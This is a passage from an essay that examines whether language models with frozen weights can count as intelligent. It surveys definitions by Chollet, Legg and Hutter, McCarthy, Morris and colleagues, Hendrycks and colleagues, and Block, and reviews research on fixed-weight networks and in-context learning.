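Chollet's reason is that the world keeps changing. In the interview with Patel, he pointed out that many insects get by on behaviour encoded in their genes. If the human environment had been equally static and predictable, he argued, we too would have evolved the perfect set of fixed responses. We evolved the ability to learn because no fixed set would do. When Patel asked why a model that had seen everything in training would need to handle anything new, Chollet answered that nobody can train a model on everything it will meet, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. He conceded that memorization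 could automate almost anything that stays the same, potentially including many jobs.

The reinforcement-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton went further in 2024 with their big world hypothesis. The hypothesis, as stated in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true however fast computing power grows. An agent that cannot fit the world into its weights has to keep choosing what to remember and forget.

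On this view, an agent may need to go on learning even in a world that never changes. For example, a courier might work in a city of 100 districts whose streets never change, spending a month in each district but able to remember the streets of only one at a time. If the courier learns one district and then stops learning, that knowledge is useful for one month in a hundred. A courier who learns each new district on arrival, and forgets the last, knows the way nearly all the time.

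Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, expressed this mathematically by treating the agent as part of its environment. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that turn black or white according to the colours of their neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so it can contain an agent, and the agent is always smaller than the grid. They defined a quantity called interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour keeps getting more complex yet stays predictable from its past. In their experiments, they measured it as how much lower an agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops.

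In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Lewandowski and colleagues designed the setting to have this property, and a score that measures the benefit of continued learning will penalize an agent that stops. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) likewise requires a good simulator to be one where the best agent of limited capacity never stops learning. Such settings are useful for testing continual learning methods, but they cannot show that the real world is like them. The evidence for that has to come from ordinary observation, and it is strong for most real problems today.

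The platonic representation hypothesis is a rival view. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, if it holds, training on a suitable range of simulated worlds will probably converge on the function that generates reality, and an agent trained that way could enter the real world without learning anything more. This is optimistic, because even an agent that perfectly understood how the world works would still have to learn about particular events, such as what happened that morning.

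Neither Chollet's argument nor the big world hypothesis establishes where learning has to take place. The courier could carry a street atlas, and a frozen model can look things up. In the formal model of Lewandowski and colleagues, every new input updates the agent's internal state. They suggest thinking of this state as a network's weights, but the definition would fit a context or a folder of notes equally well. To conclude that models with frozen weights lack general intelligence, a critic also has to show that a context and notes are poor places to keep what a model learns.

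Changing the weights doesn't guarantee success either. Lewandowski and colleagues tested networks that kept learning and found that deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, struggled to sustain their interactivity. Simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

### Adaptability without generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They want the field to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence as its goal, meaning a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns.

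Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues regard human intelligence as narrow, and they add that people do not notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is brilliant compared with other people but plays worse than an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

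Their position helps the critics of frozen models in one respect, because they propose measuring speed of learning and dismiss checklists of skills as endless. But if no human is generally intelligent, saying that a frozen model isn't either is not much of a criticism. Their measure does not mention weights, so a frozen model that learned new tasks quickly from its context would do well on it. The measure also depends on which tasks are useful, and they do not define usefulness.

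They do make one technical argument against today's language models, that errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the simplest version, each token has a probability e of containing a mistake that nothing later repairs, so an output of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 in 10,000, an output of 10,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an output of 100,000 tokens is almost never correct. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model cannot fix its earlier mistakes.

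### New ideas and the mathematics of 2026

The boldest empirical claim in the "Frozen skills" essay was that language models had never had a correct new idea. The essay asked why, after models had written trillions of tokens, there was "not one example" in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. One commenter with a doctorate in philosophy already had a modest counterexample. Claude had raised a clever objection to an idea the commenter had once considered turning into a paper, and the commenter was fairly sure the objection was not in the literature.

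A year later there were much better ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish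 line."

Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the fastest way to multiply large grids of numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids grows as n to the power 9/4, but many researchers had expected the power to be 2. A system that could only repeat views from its training data would have favoured 2, the wrong answer.

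The claim that language models produce no new ideas is therefore false. The essay had used it as evidence that the models' generalization was incredibly weak and that more scaling would not fix it, a conclusion that now has little support. The essay also said that a system unable to adapt from a small amount of data could not do research as humans do. Either these systems can adapt in that way after all, or at least some research of the highest quality does not require it, and both possibilities weaken the critics' case.

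The strict version of fetch-and-apply fails too, because no stored program contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even if Claude only recombined known techniques, recombining known pieces into something new is what Chollet said was missing. The argument from accumulating errors is also weaker than it looked, because a system can produce a proof of 17 million lines when it can use Lean to find and correct each mistake.

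The arguments about efficiency are stronger. A reader cannot tell from a proof how much training and searching went into it, and Chollet does not count trying every possibility as intelligence. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because they can practise without limit and a computer can check their answers. Psychotherapy and private negotiation, the essayist's examples, have neither advantage, so success in mathematics is only weak evidence that a machine would be good at them.

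The 2026 results do not affect Wang's definition, which does not measure intelligence by success, or the big world hypothesis, which concerns what an agent can store. They also do not solve the problem of retention, because finding a proof does not show that a frozen model keeps anything for its next task.

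## Definitions that judge a system by what it can do

Results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis matter a great deal if intelligence is the ability to get things done. Many researchers define it that way, and a defender of frozen models who rejects step 1 will probably turn to one of these definitions. Some definitions help the defender more than others. Some list learning or memory among the required abilities, and others never mention learning but are hard to satisfy without it.

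### Universal intelligence

The most general of these definitions comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one idea, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. They then turned this idea into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. An agent, written π, is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the whole history so far. An environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.

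One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head wins only 18% of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to guessing two heads wins 81%.

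The formula adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit environment has a weight of about one in a billion.

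Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, and they want to reward agents that bet on simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Gurevich's objection about the choice of programming language also applies here, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different language can change which of two agents scores higher.

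Deep Blue scores very low on this scale because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the program is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations. This agent takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

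No agent can score well without learning, although the formula has no term for it. In one simple environment, pressing the left-hand button gives a reward, and in an equally simple one, the right-hand button does. An agent that always presses the same button will fail in one of them. Learning faster also raises the score, because an agent that takes longer to find the rewarded button collects less reward. The score does not depend on how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition, and they point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

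Prior knowledge raises an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's formula, because an agent that already knows how an environment works starts collecting reward at once. Chollet's formula instead divides by prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter are closer to Chollet in their prose, where they write that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience and that intelligence lies in adapting quickly. But their formula does not separate experience from adaptation, so a model with vast pretraining would get full credit for whatever that training lets it do.

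### A fixed rule with a growing history

A frozen model fits this definition because it is a rule that takes a history (its context) and assigns a probability to each possible next output. Legg and Hutter don't specify how an agent arrives at its probabilities, so the agent doesn't have to change internally. In the coin game, a frozen model could read the record of past rounds in its context and switch its guess to two.

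The agent with the highest possible score is itself a fixed rule. Hutter named it AIXI, and it chooses each action as follows:

1. It takes the complete history of observations, rewards and actions.
2. It considers every computable environment, and judges how likely each one is from its simplicity and from how well it accounts for the history.
3. It works out what each available action would lead to in all of those environments, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

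AIXI follows this same procedure on every move, and its behaviour improves because the history gets longer. Anyone who holds that a fixed rule can never be intelligent must therefore say that the best possible agent under this definition is not intelligent. That seems hard to accept, though someone like Wang, who makes scarce resources part of his definition, would accept it.

AIXI is much weaker evidence that any actual frozen model is intelligent. No computer can run it, because K is uncomputable. It also keeps its entire history, while a real model's context fills up. If the coins' bias showed only in the first hundred rounds and those rounds had dropped out of the context, the model would go back to guessing one head. Forgetting of this kind lowers a model's score in every environment where early information matters later, but the definition does not require retention.

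Legg and Hutter's measure gives no credit for carrying lessons from one environment to the next, because it sums scores from separate environments and the agent starts afresh in each. One practical test they suggest would run an agent through environments in order, starting with the one that has the shortest program. They say testers would have to reset the agent each time, or it could cheat by learning the order. A frozen model that starts every session with an empty context already meets this condition.

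### Goals and paid work

Legg and Hutter quote a shorter definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck. Richard Sutton, co-author of the big world hypothesis, has adopted this definition. It does not mention learning, so Sutton's conviction that agents must keep learning is a view about what it takes to achieve goals in a large world. If a frozen model achieved them anyway, the definition would give no reason to deny that it was intelligent. McCarthy also spoke of "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence in people, animals and machines, so critics of frozen models can't take from him a minimum that a system must reach to count as intelligent.

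OpenAI's charter defines AGI, though not intelligence as such, by what a system can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reports the charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a frozen model can meet this standard depends on the work. Translating a contract takes an afternoon, and a model can do it with no preparation. Running a firm's accounts requires remembering for months how that firm does things. If most valuable jobs are like running the accounts, we don't need a theory of intelligence to explain why a model without notes will fail the standard, because its work will be poor.

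Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how a system works. But they doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence, because some artistic and emotional abilities have no clear price. They also worry that the definition seems to require deployment, since law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. *A Definition of AGI* adds that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

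### Capabilities, including the capability to learn

Morris, Legg and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI before offering their own. Their first principle is that a definition should concern capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious.

"Levels of AGI" grades systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The two levels above those are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". The paper rated ChatGPT and its competitors, as of September 2023, at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

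Under their third principle, metacognitive capabilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, are "key prerequisites" for generality. This is consistent with the first principle because, although learning sounds like a process, a tester can treat it as a capability. The tester gives a system a task it cannot do, lets it practise, and checks whether it improves, regardless of where it stores the improvement. A frozen model that gets better during a session passes if tested at the end of the session but may fail if tested a week later. The principle does not specify how long the improvement must last, so it supports the weaker form of step 1 but does not settle step 2.

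Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* builds on these levels by setting out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. This is needed, according to the paper, because the field has lacked an empirical way to tell how far a system has progressed toward AGI.

### A score out of 100

The most detailed attempt at such a definition is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on ability tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of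 the remaining ten is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
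| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability a frozen model most obviously lacks. Four of its points are for linking things together, such as a face with a name or a correction with the occasions when it applies. Three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for remembering things exactly. The sample questions all require remembering something from earlier. One asks the system to summarise the end of a novel draft that the user showed it yesterday, and another to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on all three kinds of memory.

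The definition gives much less weight to learning from feedback. Under on-the-spot reasoning, it gives one point to adaptation, measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards without knowing the rule and hears only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 did not earn that point. Another four points are for induction, or finding the principle behind some examples, and GPT-5 earned two. So a system can get at most five points for working out something new on the spot, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and ten for remembering information later.

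Even so, memory storage explains only ten of the 43 points by which GPT-5 fell short of 100. A system with no long-term storage could still score 90 by being perfect at everything else. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it despite the high total, so they recommend reporting the ten scores along with the sum. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would show the limitation more forcefully, because a zero for storage would make the whole result zero.

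Going by the sample questions alone, a folder of notes should earn some of the ten points, since a model that wrote down the user's grocery list yesterday can read it out today. But *A Definition of AGI* describes long contexts and retrieval from databases as "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses one strength to hide the lack of another. It objects that long contexts take a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of experience, and that fetching facts from a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. As an example of genuine memory, it suggests a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

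The practical half of this objection is sound wherever the notes fail, and tests can show where they do. The other half goes beyond what tests can show. If a system with notes answered every question about last week as well as a person would, a definition based on performance would have to credit it, however it produced the answers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to measure abilities directly rather than through workarounds, so they are less purely concerned with performance than Legg and Hutter. Whether it is fair to include memory in a definition is a separate question.

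The scores are also old, covering one model from 2023 and one from 2025. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so that score can't show any improvement in later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still took its figures for a frontier model from the 2025 table. The definition specifies tasks and leaves the judging to people, so anyone can grade a newer system, but two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that the choice of equal weights is also open to dispute.

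### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, reached a very different verdict a few months later. They answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They also say that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, and that people recognise it in one another from behaviour and conversation alone, a standard they want applied to machines too.

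*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an extract on the website Briefly, gives some of the evidence. In March 2025, human judges in a Turing test, who converse by text and guess who is human, picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Language models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed.

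In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues also argue that slower learning does not necessarily mean less intelligence. They are responding to the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of data. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who took a year.

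On Chollet's distinction, the example shows only that the two masters are equally skilled. Many people would guess that the one who needed a single year had more talent. The reply will persuade only someone who already accepts that performance is what counts, not a critic who starts from step 1. It also addresses only how slowly models learn in training, so a person could accept it and still object that a frozen model learns nothing lasting afterwards.

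Their own starting point strengthens that objection. Learning a new job over several months is a cognitive task, and nearly every adult can do it. A system that cannot do it fails at least one human task, and perhaps many, since so much human work is learned this way. The word "almost" in their definition allows for some failures, so the dispute is about how many tasks depend on retention. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found a similar difficulty, which is that they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it a human-centred bias to require human motor skills.

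Another commenter, David Duffy, defended them by comparing the models' lack of recall to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and argued that someone with such a deficit can still be generally intelligent. This answers the problem of retention better than the example of the chess masters does, because it separates the ability to think from the ability to remember the results.

### Block's lookup machine

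*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, raises an objection that applies to all definitions based purely on performance. Block argues against the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent, by describing a machine that would have this ability but no intelligence.

A conversation typed in an hour has a limited length, and English has a limited number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Imagine that a huge team writes out all of them, keeps those in which the second speaker's replies make sense, and stores these in a machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence. It can carry on like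 this for the full hour without saying anything foolish. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

Chollet makes nearly the same point with his example of an engineer who writes a program that prints the answer to an IQ question. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He adds that the system's internal workings need not resemble a human brain, and that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be as intelligent as we are. He rules out only some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as replaying other people's thoughts.

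Like a frozen model, the machine never changes, yet it would also seem to learn. If the judge mentioned her name in the first minute and asked for it in the fortieth, the machine would answer correctly, because the team kept only conversations in which the replies make sense. So a system can, in principle, show every outward sign of learning during a session while only looking up replies.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block puts the number of sensible twenty-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and assumes that an hour of conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass, given the limits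 on how densely information can be stored and how fast signals can travel. He summarised the answer in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) as a few seconds at most.

Block had already replied to the objection about size. The view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is physically impossible. He seems to be right on that narrow point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence, saying that if a gigantic table really did succeed across a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so.

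The size of the table matters a great deal, though, when we judge real machines. A language model with ten trillion weights has 10¹³ numbers for storing information, while Block's table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. If such a model holds a sensible conversation for an hour on subjects the judge chooses, it must be working out at least part of the conversation rather than looking it all up. The philosopher Tim Maudlin drew the opposite lesson on Daily Nous. He wrote that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

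Two of Block's other replies favour frozen models. He answers the objection that his machine would know nothing of recent events by saying that a system can be intelligent without such knowledge, like a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. A model whose training stopped last year is in the same position. Block also imagines beings who cannot erase memories and become senile once their memories are full, after perhaps two hundred years. He says they could still be intelligent until then. By the same reasoning, a full context would limit how long a model could stay intelligent, but the model could still have been intelligent before its context filled up.

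### The definitions compared

The table also includes Chollet's and Wang's definitions for comparison. Where a definition does not mention learning or retention, the entry states what the definition's wording implies.

| Definition | What it measures | Is learning required? | Is retention required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills, given priors, experience and difficulty | Yes | Within a task, but not between tasks |
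| Wang | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes | Yes, because past experience has to guide later behaviour |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more | Not by name, but a high score needs it | It earns reward within an environment and nothing between environments |
| McCarthy and Sutton | The computational part of the ability to achieve goals | Only where the goals need it | Only where the goals need it |
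| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Only where the work needs it | Only where the work needs it |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality across cognitive tasks | Yes, as a prerequisite for generality | Depends on how long a new skill must last |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten human cognitive abilities, scored out of 100 | Yes, for up to 5 points on the spot | Yes, for 10 points |
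| Chen and colleagues | Ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks | Yes, as far as human tasks involve it, but it need not be efficient | Only as far as "almost all" tasks involve it |
| The view Block attacks | Capacity to reply sensibly to anything people say | Only the appearance of it, within a conversation | Only within a conversation |

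## Whether a network with fixed weights can learn

Something whose parts never change can still learn, because a learner follows some rule for learning, and that rule can stay the same while the information it works on grows. Step 2 of the argument, that a frozen model acquires no new skills, often rests on the mistaken assumption that this is impossible.

### A fixed rule and a growing record

One can describe any learner with a state and two rules. The state s holds whatever the learner has picked up so far. Rule A turns the state into an action, and rule U updates the state after each new observation x:

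action = A(sₜ), and sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ)

Neither rule changes. Since the starting state is also given, the history of observations determines the current state, which could be recomputed from that history whenever it was needed instead of being stored. The learner is then a single fixed rule that maps its whole history to its next action, or to the probabilities of its next actions if it chooses at random. Legg and Hutter's agents, including AIXI, have this form, and so does a neural network in training. The network's state is its weights, and U is the procedure, unchanged throughout training, that shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

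If being a fixed function ruled out learning, nothing could learn, because any learner can be described as a fixed rule from history to action. But this does not show that frozen models do learn, because a rule that always presses the left-hand button also fits that description and does not learn.

A player with two slot machines gives a simple case of a fixed rule that does learn. The player pulls the right-hand machine five times, then the left-hand machine five times, and from then on chooses whichever machine has the higher estimate, where

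estimate = (wins + 1) / (plays + 2)

This is the expected win rate for someone who first considered every win rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). Suppose the right-hand machine pays out on four of its first five pulls and the left-hand machine on one of its first five. The estimates are 5/7 and 2/7, so the player switches back to the right on the eleventh pull. If the right-hand machine then lost eleven times in a row, its estimate would drop to 5/18, just below 2/7, and the player would switch again.

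The formula stays the same, and only the counts of wins and plays change. A critic may reasonably say that the counts are part of the player, so the player has changed. But a language model's context changes in the same way, so the critic would also have to count the context as part of the model.

### Networks that learn without changing their weights

Researchers knew long before language models that neural networks could work like this. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks, whose signals loop back so that earlier inputs affect later outputs, can approximate learning algorithms that change weights, even though their own weights are fixed. The theorem covered most networks and learning algorithms then in use. Cotter and Conwell concluded that a system "which exhibits learning behavior may exhibit no synaptic weight modifications".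 They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard training method, into one with fixed weights.

A network with fixed weights can imitate one that learns by carrying the other network's changing weights as signals. For example, suppose the learning network has one weight, w. It outputs w times its input, then corrects w by a tenth of the error times the input. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 4, the output is 2, the error is 2, and w rises by 0.4 to 1.4. In the fixed-weight version, the number 1 circulates as a signal in a loop. Connections that never change compute the correction of 0.4 and add it to the signal, which becomes 1.4, so the next answer is closer.

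In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) described networks whose weights encode a learning algorithm and whose loops store what the network has learned, much as short-term memory does. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (2010) notes that the weights can even be stored on 35mm film. It adds that a fixed-weight network usually has to be larger than the network it replaces, because it contains its own learning algorithm, and that it needs corrective feedback to keep its signals at the right values.

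The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training would find them. Two papers published in November 2016 gave evidence that it can. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 games, each with a new pair of slot machines and 100 pulls. At every step the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. They then froze the weights and ran the network on 300 new games, clearing its internal signals before each.

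The frozen network lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible method here. With the reward removed from its inputs, the network performed at chance, so it relied on feedback from the current machines rather than simply repeating a memorized sequence of pulls. The reported scores come from the best five of 100 training configurations, which somewhat overstates the method's performance but doesn't affect the basic finding.

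In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently tried much the same thing with more machines. The figures below are the average number of wins. UCB1 is a version of UCB that started with one win and one loss for each machine, like the player above.

| Machines and pulls | Random choice | UCB1 | Gittins index | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
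| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins method in the hardest setting. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate that method, and it then did equally well. A network of that kind could therefore do better with fixed weights, so the shortfall had come from how they trained the first one.

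These experiments refute step 2 as a claim about every frozen network, but they leave open how general the learning is. The slot machines were new to the networks but came from a family the networks had trained on thousands of times. A network that has learned how to learn about them may be useless at other tasks.

### How a language model learns from its context

Most language models are transformers, a type of network without internal loops. They have two substitutes for loops. Attention, a part of the transformer, lets the calculation for each token use information from earlier tokens, and each token the model produces is added to the context as input for later ones.

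A little arithmetic shows how context can do the work of a weight change. Suppose a connection has weight 2 and receives an input of 3, so its output is 6. If something earlier in the context adds 1.5 to the input, the output becomes 9, which is what a weight of 3 would have produced without the context. The same holds for a whole layer. With W for its table of weights, a for its ordinary input and d for what the context adds,

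W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W d aᵀ / (aᵀa)

In this sense, context acts as a temporary change in the weights, one that lasts only while the context is present. However, the equivalent change depends on the input. If the ordinary input had been 6, the same addition of 1.5 would have matched a weight of 2.5, so no single new set of weights would match the effect of the context for every input.

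Researchers disagree about what transformers compute from examples. According to *Illusion or Algorithm?*, by Niu, Dutta and colleagues, some attribute in-context learning to memorized training data, while others think the models have developed real algorithms. Much of the work on this uses a small problem in which the context contains pairs such as (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the model has to answer for a new number such as 5. The hidden rule, here multiplying by 3, differs from one context to the next. Several studies found that transformers do about as well as least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, and suggested that they use that method or something like gradual weight adjustment internally. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* rejects this explanation based on tests with data unlike the training data. Matching a method's results on familiar problems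 is weak evidence that a network uses the method.

A model can solve the small problem in two broad ways. Suppose it was trained only on the multipliers 2, 3 and 5, and is now given examples where the multiplier is 4. A memorizing solution uses the closest match among the multipliers from training, so it gives an answer based on 3, 5 or some mixture, while a generalizing solution works out from the examples that the multiplier is 4.

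Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that whether in-context learning generalizes depends on the diversity of the pretraining tasks. As diversity increased, transformers went from a solution that worked only on tasks like those in training to one that worked across the whole space of tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that kernel machines, which are simpler than transformers and easier to analyse, generalized first but moved toward memorization as training went on. In their account, the generalizing solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They also found that transformers memorize through the statistics of the training tasks that their theory predicts.

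Variety in training can also hurt performance. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that giving rare tasks a larger share of pretraining helps a model pick out the right task later, but harms its performance on unseen tasks if training data are limited. These findings all come from small numerical problems, and nobody knows how well they apply to large language models. Still, they suggest that whether a frozen model can learn depends partly on what it was trained on, even among models with the same design.

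### Identifying a task and learning one

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if pretraining data are a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in its context, with its weights unchanged. But they concluded that such a model mainly recognises which task it faces, and does less to learn the task itself. Critics can cite this conclusion, which is similar to Chollet's idea that models fetch stored programs.

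The contrast between recognition and learning is less sharp than it sounds. Picking one task out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and most people would call that recognition. The slot-machine player also picks from a list, which contains every possible pair of win rates, and most people would call that learning. The two cases differ in how much the list covers and how much evidence it takes to narrow it down. The player's list doesn't include a machine that pays out on exactly every third pull, so the player would never discover that pattern. A frozen model has gaps too, and the dispute over step 2 is better described as a dispute about how large they are.

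One way to look for them is to compare learning in context with learning by changing weights. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the model Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line it fell on in the grid of possible pairs. In one condition, they put the labelled examples in the context. In the other, they fine-tuned the model, adjusting its weights using the same examples in the same order. They then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs.

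The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but the frozen model was more influenced by its pretraining. It tended to separate the labels as if the question were which of the two numbers was larger, and it overused the values in its examples. Some of this remained even after 200 examples of each label.

The model also failed badly when the examples strictly alternated between the labels. It gave every new pair whichever label came next in the sequence, regardless of the numbers, even when the context had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

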